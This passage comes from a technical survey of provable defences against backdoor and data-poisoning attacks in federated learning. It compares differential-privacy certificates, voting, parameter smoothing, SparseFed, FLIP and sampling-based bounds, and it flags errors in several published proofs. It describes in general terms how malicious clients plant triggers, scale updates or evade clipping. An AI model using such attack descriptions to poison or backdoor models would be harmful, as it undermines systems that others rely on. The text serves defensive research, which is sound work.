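The second guarantee, certified attack inefficacy, concerns how well an attack works on average, not whether one prediction changes. Ma, Zhu and Hsu proved a version of it for pooled data in 2019. The guarantee uses a loss that is low when the model does what the attacker wants. For a backdoor, this could be the model's error on triggered images, with the target label counted as correct.

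Let $J(D)$ be the average loss over the models that clean training could produce, $J(D')$ the same average under attack, and $\bar{C}$ the largest value that the loss can take. If the loss is never negative, then with $k$ malicious clients

$$J(D') \ge \max\left\{e^{-k\varepsilon}J(D) - \frac{1-e^{-k\varepsilon}}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}\,\delta\,\bar{C},\ 0\right\}$$

Suppose the clean model gives the target label 10% confidence on triggered images, a cross-entropy loss of 2.3. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and negligible $\delta$, five malicious clients cannot reduce the average loss below 1.40, equivalent to about 25% confidence. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the lower bound falls to 0.19, or about 83% confidence, which offers very little protection. Cross-entropy has no maximum, so the defender has to cap it for the theorem to apply.

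The bound also implies that an attacker needs at least about $\ln\tau/\varepsilon$ clients to divide the loss by $\tau$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, halving the loss takes at least seven clients.

### Why a smaller ε can certify fewer clients

If the confidences stayed the same, halving $\varepsilon$ would double $K$. But a smaller $\varepsilon$ requires more noise, which makes the model's predictions less confident. Suppose the server lowers $\varepsilon$ from 0.5 to 0.1 and the average confidences change from 0.8 and 0.1 to 0.4 and 0.3. $K$ falls from 2.1 to 1.4, despite the stricter privacy.

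Xie and colleagues found this trade-off in all three of their main experiments, which were two-class classification tasks. They trained each model for only one to three rounds and started the CIFAR model from one already trained on similar photographs. For each $\varepsilon$, they averaged the results of 1,000 training runs. The table shows the $\varepsilon$ at which the certificate covered the largest number of malicious clients.

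| Data | Task | Clients (per round) | Best $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy without noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | digit 0 or 1 | 200 (20) | 0.63 | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR | airplane or bird | 200 (40) | 0.15 | 64.4% | 81.9% |
| Sentiment140 | positive or negative tweet | 805 (10) | 0.22 | about 55% | 64.3% |

On MNIST, the certificate covered about four malicious clients at the best setting, and the model was still useful. With more noise, at $\varepsilon = 0.28$, accuracy fell to 72.8%. The other two results are much weaker than they look because random guessing would be right half the time, and the tweet classifier that tolerated the most malicious clients was hardly better than that.

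Ten-class tasks need a larger $\varepsilon$ to reach reasonable accuracy, and Xie and colleagues report relatively small certified numbers for them. Longer training would also raise $\varepsilon$, so the values in the table partly reflect the small number of training rounds.

Uneven data reduced the number of malicious clients the certificate could cover, because it made the models less accurate and narrowed the confidence gap. The best $\varepsilon$ did not rise or fall steadily as the data became more uneven. On MNIST it was 0.62 with evenly spread data, 0.28 with moderately uneven data and 0.41 with more uneven data.

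Clipping the whole update to a fixed limit worked best on MNIST, while clipping to the median length of the clients' updates worked best on the other two datasets. The median reveals a little about the clients, so certificates based on it slightly overstate robustness.

### How close real attacks came

The attackers in these experiments added a triangle to the corner of their images, split the triangle among several clients, or swapped labels. Some also multiplied their updates by up to 100, and others optimised their updates to do the most damage. On CIFAR, Xie and colleagues compared certified accuracy with accuracy under four of these attacks, averaging over 100 training runs. The attack column gives the lowest of the four accuracies.

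| $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy under attack, 2 malicious | Certified accuracy, 2 malicious | Certified accuracy, 3 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 88.1% | 87.7% | 17.7% | 1.4% |
| 0.65 | 87.4% | 87.5% | 28.2% | 4.3% |
| 0.53 | 86.5% | 86.5% | 37.8% | 11.5% |
| 0.32 | 85.2% | 85.1% | 48.5% | 21.9% |

With five malicious clients, certified accuracy was below 1% at every setting, and with ten it was zero. Accuracy under attack never fell below 82%, even with ten malicious clients, whereas accuracy with plain averaging and no defence fell to 51% under the scaled attacks. The training procedure resisted these attacks well, but the proof accounts for very little of that resistance. Robust rules such as the median and the trimmed mean did about as well against the scaled attacks and somewhat worse against the optimised ones.

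Xie and colleagues calculated certified accuracy on clean test images, so the figures don't show how many triggered images the certificate would cover.

The lower bound on the attacker's loss was closer to the loss measured in real attacks. The two nearly matched when there were few malicious clients, especially if those clients poisoned all their data, but the gap widened as the number of malicious clients grew. Multiplying the updates by 50 or 100 made almost no difference, as we would expect when the server clips them.

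### How many training runs the average needs

Nobody can calculate the average confidence of a neural network over all possible training runs. The server has to repeat the whole federated training many times and average the results. Xie and colleagues calculate the margin of error as in CRFL, but they count training runs instead of noisy copies and accept a 1% chance of a mistake in each bound. For measured averages of 0.8 and 0.1 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and negligible $\delta$, their method gives these results:

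| Training runs | Margin | Malicious clients covered |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | none |
| 100 | 0.15 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 0.015 | 9 |

Covering a single malicious client takes about 25 runs, and knowing the averages exactly would raise the number covered to ten. The confidence level applies to one input at a time. Under Cao and colleagues' stricter standard, which must hold for a whole test set, 1,000 runs would cover six malicious clients instead of eight.

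The certificate applies to the class with the highest average across the trained models. A service that trains once and deploys the result has no certificate for its predictions, even if it trained with a very small $\varepsilon$. It would have to keep all the models and average their answers, and each model requires a full run of federated training. Averaging also improves accuracy: on CIFAR, single models trained at $\varepsilon = 0.53$ were right 78.6% of the time on average, while 100 of them together reached 86.5%.

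Repeated training also weakens the method's original privacy guarantee. Every run uses the clients' data again, so by the standard calculation the total $\varepsilon$ for $O$ runs is $O\varepsilon$. Xie and colleagues suggest a compromise of 70 runs at $\varepsilon = 0.145$, which certified some CIFAR images against about four malicious clients at 80% confidence. The total $\varepsilon$ is then about 10, which allows one client to change the probability of an outcome by a factor of more than 25,000. Robustness does not weaken in the same way, because the malicious clients influence each run separately and the per-run $\varepsilon$ still limits how far they can move the average.

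### Noise that clients add themselves

Example-level privacy usually moves the noise from the server to the clients. In every local training step, a client clips each example's gradient and adds noise to the sum. Each example belongs to only one client, so the $\varepsilon$ of the whole system is the largest $\varepsilon$ of any client, not the sum over clients. The formulas for $K$ and the attacker's loss stay the same, except that $k$ is now the number of poisoned examples.

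Xie and colleagues tested this with ten clients. On MNIST at an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.4, the certificate covered up to 12 poisoned images. Client-level training at a similar $\varepsilon$ covered about five malicious clients, who together could poison hundreds of images. (Elsewhere, the paper reports a maximum of four clients on MNIST, at $\varepsilon = 0.63$.) An example-level guarantee extends to a whole client only if we multiply $\varepsilon$ by the number of examples the client holds. For a client with 60 images and $\varepsilon = 0.36$, that gives about 22, which is far too large to certify anything.

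The guarantee also requires every client, including the malicious ones, to follow the training program. Xie and colleagues consider this realistic because clients often run a program that the service supplies. The guarantee can cover the hospital that trains honestly on a tampered batch of scans, provided the batch is small, but not a client that the attacker fully controls, because that client can skip the clipping and the noise.

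*Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), accepted for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy 2027, reports a backdoor attack on federated learning with example-level noise that succeeded 90.3% of the time on average against six defences. The attack doesn't contradict the example-level certificate, because the malicious clients control their own training and need not add the required noise. Client-level training doesn't depend on their cooperation, because the server clips every update it receives.

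### Tighter certificates from the whole privacy curve

More careful privacy accounting can improve a certificate without changing the training. For example-level privacy, Xie and colleagues recalculated $\varepsilon$ for an earlier method whose privacy accounting left out the random selection of clients. With ten of 30 clients taking part in each of 200 rounds, $\varepsilon$ fell from 2.70 to 0.87. If the model's confidence is 0.8 in the top class and 0.1 in the runner-up, this raises $K$ from 0.4 to 1.2, which is enough to certify against one poisoned example instead of none.

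The formula for $K$ has a further weakness, because it uses a single pair of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. Any training procedure satisfies the definition for many pairs, and its privacy profile is the curve $\delta(\varepsilon)$ that gives the smallest $\delta$ for each $\varepsilon$. Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, use the whole curve. They calculate it for all the attacker's changes at once, instead of applying the bound for one change $k$ times. If the winner's share of predictions is at least $p_1$ and the runner-up's is at most $p_2$, the prediction is safe when

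$$\max_{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon}\left(p_1 - \delta(\varepsilon)\right) + \max_{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon}\left(1 - p_2 - \delta(\varepsilon)\right) > 1$$

The first term is the lowest share the attack can push the winner down to. The second is one minus the highest share the runner-up can reach.

The difference can be large. Suppose the server trains for a single round with all clients and uses noise four times as large as the clipping limit. At $\delta = 10^{-5}$, this gives an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.93. With shares of 0.8 and 0.1, the formula of Xie and colleagues then certifies robustness to one malicious client. For Gaussian noise, the full curve gives the radius of Cohen and colleagues, which is 1.06 standard deviations, or 4.2 clipping limits. The same training therefore tolerates four malicious clients that join, or two existing clients that turn malicious. Neither paper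 contains this example.

Saxena and colleagues apply their method to pooled data, where the attacker adds or removes training examples. Client-level federated training has the same structure, with clipped updates in place of clipped gradients, so the method should carry over. Their analysis would need one adjustment, because it assumes that each participant enters a round independently, while the server in Xie and colleagues' method selects a fixed number of clients.

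They also treat additions and removals separately. For 100 changes, they check all 101 possible splits between the two and use the worst one, which gives a better certificate than applying one bound to every split. In their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the method certified more predictions than accounting based on Rényi divergence, a common way of tracking privacy loss.

Saxena and colleagues also found an error in a 2023 certificate by Liu and colleagues, which Rose and Oprea describe as an improved analysis of how privacy degrades when several examples change. According to Saxena and colleagues, that analysis assumed that several altered examples together could shift the sum of gradients no further than one could. In fact, ten examples can shift it ten times as far, so the published certificates overstated the robustness. Saxena and colleagues' method still requires many trained models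 to estimate the shares.

Their framework also covers voting. Suppose we pick one of $N$ group models at random and use its answer. If the attacker can alter $R$ of the groups, the answer comes from an altered model with probability at most $R/N$, so the procedure is differentially private with $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = R/N$. Substituting these values into the condition above gives $p_1 - p_2 > 2R/N$, the same lead of two votes per altered group that the counting argument requires.

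This makes it possible to combine voting with noise on the test photo. If $\delta_b(\varepsilon)$ is the privacy profile of that noise, the profile of the combination is

$$\delta_c(\varepsilon) = \frac{R}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{R}{N}\right)\delta_b(\varepsilon)$$

Suppose 500 group models each classify many noisy copies of a photo, and "car" receives 80% of all the votes and "bird" 10%. If the attacker can alter 50 groups, the formula also covers any trigger up to about 0.85 standard deviations of the noise. Saxena and colleagues prove the formula for altered training examples, but their proof depends only on the number of altered groups, so it should also hold for 50 malicious clients when the server assigns each client to one fixed group. The certificate would then guarantee that the deployed system gives the photo with the trigger the same label that honest training would have given the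 photo without it.

However, the trigger has to be small. For the guarantee to cover the white three-by-three patch from the earlier example, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 6, which would hide a photo whose pixel values run from 0 to 1.

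## Other provable bounds and whether they certify a prediction

CRFL, FLCert and the differential privacy certificates all concern the label of one input. Researchers also call many other federated defences provable or certified, but their theorems bound something else, such as the model's average loss. To certify a prediction, a theorem must prove that the prediction stays the same under any attack within a stated limit.

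The conditions given earlier from *CRFL* and from Rose and Oprea both have this form. Some theorems that fail this test become certificates after one more step, but that step can require a great deal of computation.

### Robust aggregation and the average loss

In *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025) assume a trusted server that holds some clean examples. In every round, the server computes the loss of each client's model on these examples, splits the models into a low-loss and a high-loss group, and averages the low-loss group. It doesn't need to know how many clients are malicious. In a CIFAR-10 test with ten clients, five of them malicious and swapping labels from round 15 onwards, this method had an accuracy of 64.9%, compared with 31.8% for plain averaging.

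The theory starts from an assumption that the loss on the server's examples is always within $\delta$ of the true average loss $f$. Suppose the server keeps only the single best model. Its loss on the server's examples cannot be higher than that of any honest client's model, so

$$f(w_{t+1}) \le \frac{1}{H}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}} f(w_i) + 2\delta$$

where $H$ is the number of honest clients. The attacker's models do not appear on the right-hand side. Kritharakis and colleagues use this to bound the optimality gap, the difference between the final loss and the lowest possible one. They omit the full proofs, and the inequality covers a server that keeps one model, whereas the method they tested averages a group.

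The loss is an average over ordinary inputs, so a backdoor barely changes it. Suppose one photo in 10,000 shows a green car and the backdoored model has a loss of 10 on each of these photos. This adds 0.001 to the average, and a server with 1,000 clean photos probably has no green car among them. An artificial pixel pattern adds nothing, since it never appears in ordinary photos. A backdoored model could even have the lowest loss, for example because the attacker trained it for longer. A server that keeps only the model with the lowest loss would then adopt it unchanged. The attacker would achieve model replacement without scaling its update, and the inequality would still hold.

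In *FedGreed*, Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues (2025) sort the models by loss and add them to the average one at a time until the loss stops falling. They argue that an attacked model at the top of the list "makes little damage", because it has a lower loss than at least one honest model. This is reasonable for the attacks they tested, label flipping and random noise, which damage ordinary accuracy, but it doesn't hold for backdoors.

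A loss bound limits the number of mistakes. With cross-entropy loss, if the model predicts the wrong label, it gave the correct one a confidence of at most 50%, so the loss on that input is at least 0.69. An average loss of 0.07 therefore allows mistakes on at most about 10% of inputs. But the bound doesn't identify those inputs, and the attacker may have chosen them.

### Robust aggregation and the parameter error

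Other theorems in this family bound the distance between the trained model and the best model for the honest clients' data. Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, proved that no algorithm can guarantee a distance of zero when the clients' data differ. With $f$ malicious clients among $n$, the expected squared distance in the worst case is at least a constant times

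$$\frac{f}{n-f}\cdot\frac{G^2}{\mu^2}$$

Here $G$ measures how much the honest clients' gradients differ, and $\mu$ measures how strongly the loss curves around its minimum. With two malicious clients among 20, the distance is at least on the order of $G/(3\mu)$, however long training continues. When the loss is strongly convex, the paper's algorithm, ByzULDP, matches the full lower bound, including the privacy term, up to a constant factor. Any certificate built on such a bound would have to tolerate this distance. The bound applies to the average over training runs, so a single run may end up further away.

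ByzULDP also provides client-level differential privacy, but this doesn't automatically give the certificate from the previous section. Its privacy definition compares two versions of the honest clients' data while the malicious clients' strategy stays fixed. The $\varepsilon$ therefore covers a client that changes its data but still follows the training program, not an honest client that starts sending arbitrary updates.

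Fenaux and colleagues support their combined defence with a theory based on how far malicious updates deviate from honest ones. Robust aggregation stops attacks that deviate a lot, and fine-tuning on clean data removes backdoors that deviate little. In their propositions, each defence has a deviation threshold, and they conjecture that a good combination leaves no gap between the two thresholds. Neither claim concerns a particular prediction, and the evidence that the gap closes is experimental.

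### SparseFed and the drift of the model

*SparseFed* (Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2021) limits how many parameters can change in a round. The server clips each update, averages them, and applies only the $k$ largest entries of the result. It stores the rest and adds them to the next round's average. Malicious clients usually want to move different parameters from the honest majority, so their changes are rarely among the top $k$.

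The theorem bounds the drift, which is the sum of the absolute differences between the parameters of the attacked model and the clean one. Panda and colleagues call this bound a certified radius, but a smaller radius is better in SparseFed because it limits how far an attack can move the model, whereas a larger one is better in CRFL because it is the size of the largest trigger that provably cannot change a prediction.

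The bound accounts for how a small early difference between the two models grows, because it makes the honest clients' updates differ too, which widens the gap. If the server updates all $d$ parameters at learning rate $\lambda$, each round can multiply the gap by up to $1 + \lambda d c$, where $c$ limits how much one entry of the update changes as the model drifts. If the server updates only $k$ entries, this limit is $1 + 2\lambda k c$. For logistic regression, $c$ is 1/4. On MNIST, with 7,840 weights, $k = 100$ and a learning rate of 0.1, sparsification lowers the limit from 197 to 6.

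The published formula for the total drift is

$$R = \Lambda\,(1 + 2kc)^{\Lambda}\,(\rho + 2\gamma)$$

where $\Lambda$ is the sum of the learning rates over all rounds, $\rho$ is the malicious clients' contribution to one round's average, and $\gamma$ is the error from holding back the smaller entries. The proof relies on the inequality $1 + 2\lambda kc \le (1 + 2kc)^{\lambda}$, which fails for learning rates between 0 and 1. In the example, the left side is 6 and the right side is 1.48. After ten rounds, the formula gives a drift of 51 times $(\rho + 2\gamma)$, but adding up the rounds one by one gives 1.2 million times. The round-by-round procedure in the paper's appendix avoids this mistake, so a defender should use that instead. The correction is not in the paper.

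A bound on drift does not by itself certify a prediction. Panda and colleagues argue only that models very close to each other are likely to predict the same label. For logistic regression, it is easy to get from a drift bound to a certificate. A label's score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, the lead of one label over another can change by at most the drift. A prediction is therefore certified if its lead is larger than the drift bound. But even if $\rho + 2\gamma$ were only 0.001, the drift bound in the example would be about 1,200, far more than any lead such a model is likely to have.

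For a neural network, the server could add noise to the parameters and take a vote, as in CRFL. Panda and colleagues describe smoothing at test time as complementary to their method. With that method, they measured a drift of 31,000 in L1 norm on CIFAR-10, less than half the 73,000 they found with clipping alone. Their model had about 7 million parameters, so the Euclidean length of this drift is at least 12. With vote shares of 0.7 and 0.1 for the top two classes, the vote tolerates a shift of about 0.9 standard deviations of the noise. The noise would therefore need a standard deviation of at least about 13 on every parameter, which would make the model useless.

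SparseFed did well as an empirical defence. In a simulation with 100,000 devices, 2% of them malicious and sending identical updates, the attack succeeded on 4.6% of the CIFAR-10 images the attackers chose under SparseFed, and on all of them under clipping alone.

### FLIP and reconstructed triggers

In *FLIP*, Zhang, Tao and colleagues have the honest clients carry out the defence. Each client searches for a small pattern that, when added to its clean images, makes the current shared model give many of them the same target label. If the model has a backdoor, this search may find a pattern close to the trigger. The client then trains on images stamped with the pattern but correctly labelled, so its update works against the backdoor. When in use, the model also rejects inputs on which its confidence is below a threshold.

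The analysis covers fixed patch triggers, such as a square in the corner of an image. It assumes cross-entropy loss, logistic regression, plain federated averaging, and one honest and one malicious client. The main theorem gives a limit $\alpha$ such that, if no pixel of the reconstructed trigger differs from the real one by more than $\alpha$, the model's loss on triggered images, measured against the attacker's target label, is at least as high as it would have been without the defence.

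This theorem compares a defended model with an undefended one under the same attack, whereas a certificate compares an attacked model with a clean one. Suppose the defence lowers the model's confidence in "bird" on a photo of a green car from 99% to 90%. The loss rises from 0.01 to 0.105, so the theorem holds, but the label is still "bird". A rule that rejects predictions below 95% confidence would reject the photo. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the number of triggered images rejected this way, but evaluating it requires the real trigger, as does checking the condition on $\alpha$. They therefore call the analysis an oracle view.

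They also argue that certified accuracy is suited to attacks on test inputs, and that for attacks on training it makes more sense to certify the model's behaviour during training. But CRFL and FLCert both certify individual predictions against training attacks.

The experiments used neural networks, which the theorem doesn't cover. In the harder setting, the attackers took part in every round:

| Dataset | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, FLIP | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, FLIP |
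|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 1.93% | 98.7% | 96.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.99% | 17.65% | 80.4% | 73.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.73% | 22.90% | 77.8% | 71.3% |

Most of the eight other defences in the comparison failed almost completely on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Attacks succeeded less often against Krum than against FLIP on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but Krum's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 40.3%. When each attacker took part in only one round, FLIP reduced attack success to between 0.13% and 7.83%, but several of the robust aggregation rules did better on CIFAR-10.

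### What the whole-process method certifies

The method of Zhou and colleagues extends CRFL by reweighting the clients before aggregation and then aggregating with a weighted geometric median. Its theorem gives a radius for each input, which is the right form for a certificate. Like CRFL's, this radius assumes a single attack round in which the number of malicious clients, the scaling factor and the share of poisoned examples are known.

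The reported radii are implausibly large. With four malicious clients among 20, the largest radius was about 24,000, compared with 1.06 for CRFL (after undoing the logarithm that Zhou and colleagues apply). The loan records have 90 features, and the attack caps altered values at 1. If the features run from 0 to 1, as this suggests, no record can move by more than about 9.5. A radius of 24,000 would then mean that no change to the poisoned records' features could matter.

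Almost all of this radius comes from the reweighting, without which the largest radius was 0.35. In these tests, the server gave every attacker a below-average weight, even when there was only one attacker, and the formula produces a very large radius when an attacker's weight is very small. But as with RFA in CRFL, the attackers' updates also affect the honest clients' weights, and the formula has no term for this. A defender can rely on the certificate only if the weights are the same in the clean and attacked runs, but the method is designed to make them differ.

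The comparison with other defences has problems too. Zhou and colleagues report the same radius for Krum as for CRFL in every setting, but Krum, as they describe it, adds no noise in the attack round, and the formula gives a radius of zero without that noise. They also average each method's certified accuracy over trigger sizes from zero up to that method's own largest radius, so the 76% for their method and the 69% for CRFL cover different ranges of trigger sizes.

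### Noise and sampling on pooled data

Certificates for pooled data do certify a prediction, but only up to a certain number of altered training examples. They work like randomized smoothing, applied to the whole training set instead of a single photo. As Rose and Oprea describe it, RAB adds Gaussian noise to every training example, trains a model, repeats this many times and takes a vote. If an attacker alters $m$ images by a distance of 1 each, the training set moves by $\sqrt{m}$. With vote shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the certificate holds for shifts of up to 1.28 standard deviations, so with noise of standard deviation 1 it covers one altered image but not two.

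BagFlip instead trains each model on a small random sample of the data and randomly changes some pixel values and labels. Most samples then contain few or no poisoned examples. But BagFlip changes pixels and labels with the same probabilities, so it can certify against relabelled examples only when a pixel has as many possible values as there are labels.

Rose and Oprea's framework combines sampling with a free choice of noise for images and labels, and adds noise to the test photo as well. The main difficulty is that the number of possible samples is astronomically large. They solve this by grouping the samples by the number $s$ of poisoned examples in them, since the worst case depends only on $s$. With Gaussian noise on the images and unaltered labels, an attack can change any label's share of the vote by at most

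$$\Delta = \sum_{s} P(s)\left[2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{s\,\varepsilon_f^2 + \varepsilon_{te}^2}}{2\sigma}\right) - 1\right]$$

where $P(s)$ is the probability that a sample contains $s$ poisoned examples, and $\varepsilon_f$ and $\varepsilon_{te}$ limit the changes to training images and to the test photo. The prediction is certified if the winner's lead exceeds $2\Delta$. This is the simplest version, and the paper also uses sharper measures that need a smaller lead.

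Suppose the training set has 10,000 images, 20 of them poisoned, and each model trains on 100 images drawn at random. About 82% of the samples contain no poisoned image. With noise of standard deviation 1, the formula gives these requirements:

| What the attacker may do to the 20 images | Trigger on the test photo | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|
| change each by up to 1, keep the label | none | 0.14 |
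| change each by up to 1, keep the label | up to 0.5 | 0.48 |
| anything, including relabelling | none | 0.36 |
| anything, including relabelling | up to 0.5 | 0.69 |

The last two rows assume that a single poisoned image spoils the whole sample. A trigger of 0.5 is only half the change from black to white in one pixel, so allowing for even a small trigger weakens the guarantee considerably.

Rose and Oprea tested the framework on telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, with triggers of size up to 1 and unaltered labels. It kept over 45% certified accuracy with 2% of the training images poisoned, whereas RAB's became trivial beyond 0.5%. Limiting the content of the poisoned images helped only when the limit was tight, and on MNIST a limit of 2 gave certificates hardly better than no limit. Adding noise to the labels helped only in tasks with two classes.

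### One malicious client, or a few bad records

As Panda and colleagues also note, one malicious client can exceed any limit on poisoned examples. Suppose the 10,000 images in the example belong to 20 clients with 500 each, and one client is malicious. Only 0.6% of the samples would contain none of its images, so certification would require a lead above 1.99. Even a unanimous vote has a lead of only 1, and it could certify a prediction only if each sample had at most 13 images. RAB would need noise with a standard deviation of about 17 even if the client changed each image by only 1.

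The client could also invent extra images, which Rose and Oprea's limit doesn't allow. Or it could skip the sampling and the noise, which the clients would have to carry out themselves.

These certificates may still be useful to a few organisations that trust each other's training but not all of their own records. The proof applies to any training procedure that turns a noisy sample into a model, and federated averaging among honest clients can be that procedure. Suppose five hospitals hold 2,000 scans each and each suspects that up to four of its scans are bad, which makes up to 20 bad scans in 10,000, as in the table. For each model, the server draws 100 record numbers at random and each hospital trains only on its own scans with those numbers, so no scan leaves its hospital.

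A lead of 0.36 then certifies a prediction against any tampering with those 20 scans, including relabelling, as long as nobody alters the new scan. This includes backdoors that use a feature already present in the scan, like the green paint on the car. The limit applies to the total, so all 20 bad scans could come from one hospital. The hospitals' estimates could also be somewhat too low, since a unanimous vote could certify a prediction against up to 69 bad scans. If one hospital had 100, the certificates would no longer hold, and nobody could tell from the votes.

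## What certification costs and how far it scales

Voting, parameter smoothing and differential privacy all need many models to answer a single query, and their resource demands differ mainly because they get those models in different ways. Voting splits the clients into groups, so each model learns from less data. Parameter smoothing makes noisy copies of one trained model. Differential privacy repeats the whole training with fresh noise.

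The table compares the three methods. The voting figures come from Cao and colleagues, except for the accuracy, which Nakada and colleagues measured. Most of the other figures come from the two papers by Xie and colleagues. The accuracies are for different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| | Voting | Parameter smoothing | Client-level differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 89.7% on ten digits, with 20 groups | higher than voting at σ = 0.01, lower with more noise | 97.4% on two digits at ε = 0.63 (99.7% without noise) |
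| Training work per client | about the same as ordinary training | the same as ordinary training | up to 1,000 times ordinary training |
| Models queried per input | 15 to 500 | 1,000 noisy copies of one model | up to 1,000 |
| Models stored | 15 to 500 | 1 | up to 1,000 |
| Formal privacy limit | none | none | ε per run, which adds up over the runs |
| Secure aggregation | possible, but a sum may contain only one or two updates | possible | conflicts with clipping by the server |
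| Largest model certified | ResNet20 and a two-layer LSTM | logistic regression with 36,848 weights | small convolutional network and a two-layer LSTM |

### Accuracy without an attack

With voting, using more groups lowers accuracy because each model has less data to learn from. If 1,000 clients hold 60 images each, each model learns from about 300 images with 200 groups and about 120 with 500. Cao and colleagues found that using more groups let the method tolerate more malicious clients but reduced its accuracy when there were none. With 500 groups, certified accuracy against 100 malicious clients was 81%, so accuracy without an attack was at least 81%.

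Nakada and colleagues tried dividing their 100 clients into 16 different numbers of groups, from 1 to 100, and hashed grouping resisted attacks best with 20. With 20 groups and 50 images per client, the vote classified 89.7% of test images correctly with hashed groups and 90.2% with *CARVY-FL*.

Small federations lose the most from being split into groups. If nine companies train together, certifying a prediction against one malicious member takes at least three groups, so each model learns from about a third of the data. Certifying against two malicious members takes at least five groups, one of which is a single company. With nine groups, every company trains alone, so there is no federated training.

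Parameter smoothing can reduce accuracy very little when the noise is low. When Cao and colleagues ran CRFL on their own neural networks, with a clipping limit of 15 and noise of 0.01, it was more accurate than voting on all five datasets when no client was malicious. But CRFL's theorem gives no certified radius for neural networks, so these models had no valid certificate.

The noise also becomes harder to tolerate as models grow, because its norm rises with the square root of the number of parameters. At σ = 0.01, the norm is 0.89 for the MNIST model with 7,840 weights and about 16 for the image model in the original backdoor experiments, which has 2.7 million parameters. With a clipping limit of 15, the noise would therefore have a larger norm than the clipped model. A higher limit lets the weights be larger relative to the noise, but it also shrinks the certified radius in the formula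 for logistic regression, by a factor of about four when the limit goes from 3 to 15.

With differential privacy, accuracy depends on ε. Xie and colleagues report these averages for single models over 1,000 training runs:

| Task | No noise | Light noise | Moderate noise | Heavy noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit 0 or 1 | 99.7% | 98.9% (ε = 0.87) | 89.2% (ε = 0.42) | 72.8% (ε = 0.28) |
| Airplane or bird | 81.9% | 80.1% (ε = 0.55) | 73.1% (ε = 0.24) | 64.4% (ε = 0.15) |
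| Positive or negative tweet | 64.3% | 60.8% (ε = 0.74) | 58.0% (ε = 0.41) | 55.3% (ε = 0.22) |

Accuracy drops little until ε falls below about 0.5. For the digits, the certificate covers the largest number of malicious clients at ε = 0.63, which is above that threshold. For the photographs and tweets, it covers the largest number only at about the heavy-noise settings in the table, where accuracy is lowest.

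These simulations probably make differential privacy look worse than it would be in a large system. The server adds noise to the sum of the updates and then divides by the number of clients in the round. Each round of the digit experiment had 20 clients, and the noise on each parameter of the average had a standard deviation of about 0.06. With 2,000 clients in each round out of 20,000, the same noise setting would give nearly the same ε, but the noise on the average would be 100 times smaller.

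The server could instead use 100 times as much noise and keep the accuracy of the small system. That would cut ε by a factor of roughly 100 and, if δ is small enough, let the certificate cover roughly 100 times as many malicious clients, though their share of all clients would stay about the same. Xie and colleagues did not test this, and their largest simulation had 805 clients.

### Training work

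A client's work depends on how many rounds it joins. In the comparison by Cao and colleagues, ordinary training takes 1,000 rounds and the server picks 10% of the clients each time, so a client joins 100 rounds on average. With 500 groups, each group trains for 100 rounds and all its members join every round, so each client also joins 100. The server receives 100,000 updates in both cases.

Each group model can stop training sooner than a single model trained on all 1,000 clients because it only has to fit the data of two. A group model converged in fewer than 100 rounds, while the single model needed about 1,000. After 100 rounds, FLCert certified 73% of test images against 100 malicious clients on moderately uneven MNIST data, and longer training raised this only to 74%.

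The costs match when the groups are fixed, or when they are random but small and few enough. On the activity data from 30 phone users, some predictions were certified with 500 random pairs of users, which put each user in about 33 groups. *CARVY-FL* adds one pass over each client's data before forming the groups. Its training algorithm, SCAFFOLD, also sends a correction vector with the model, which roughly doubles the traffic.

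Parameter smoothing adds nothing to the clients' work, since the server does the clipping, adds the noise and trains only once.

A single differentially private run also adds little computing time. In the tweet experiment, Xie and colleagues measured 6.11 seconds per round, compared with 6.06 for plain federated averaging, and calculating the certificates took 0.04 seconds after the models had made their predictions. Repeating the training takes much longer. At three rounds per run, 1,000 runs took about five hours of computing. If the model needed 1,000 rounds per run, 1,000 runs would take about ten weeks at the same speed.

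Xie and colleagues point out that the runs can go in parallel on several GPUs. This helps in a simulation, but in a real system the clients do the training. A phone that would join 100 rounds of ordinary training would have to join 100,000, even if the runs were parallel. The compromise of 70 runs would still require 7,000 rounds, for a certificate that holds with 80% confidence.

### Storing and querying the models

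Cao and colleagues consider storing and querying 500 models manageable, because the models can run in parallel and compression can shrink them. This seems right for a small model on a server, since 500 networks of 2.7 million parameters each need about 5.4 gigabytes.

This argument is less convincing for the phone keyboards that made federated learning popular, because they predict the next word on the phone itself. The phone would have to store 500 models and run them all for each word, or send what the user types to a server. Sending the text would defeat much of the purpose of keeping the training data on the phone.

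CRFL needs more copies but much less storage, because a server can store just the trained model and the random seed and recreate the 1,000 noisy copies when it needs them. Each prediction still takes 1,000 model evaluations, which is trivial for logistic regression but would take a lot of compute for a large network.

Differential privacy has the highest cost here, because a deployed service has to keep and query every separately trained model.

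### The conflict with secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server see the sum of the clients' updates but no individual update. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. If two clients' updates are 0.10 and −0.06 and their secret number is 5.30, the server receives 5.40 and −5.36. Neither value alone reveals the update behind it, but their sum is the correct total, 0.04.

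CRFL works with this protocol because the server clips the finished average and adds noise to it. However, CRFL's radius assumes a known limit on how much a malicious client scales its update, and a server that sees only the sum can't check whether any client has exceeded that limit.

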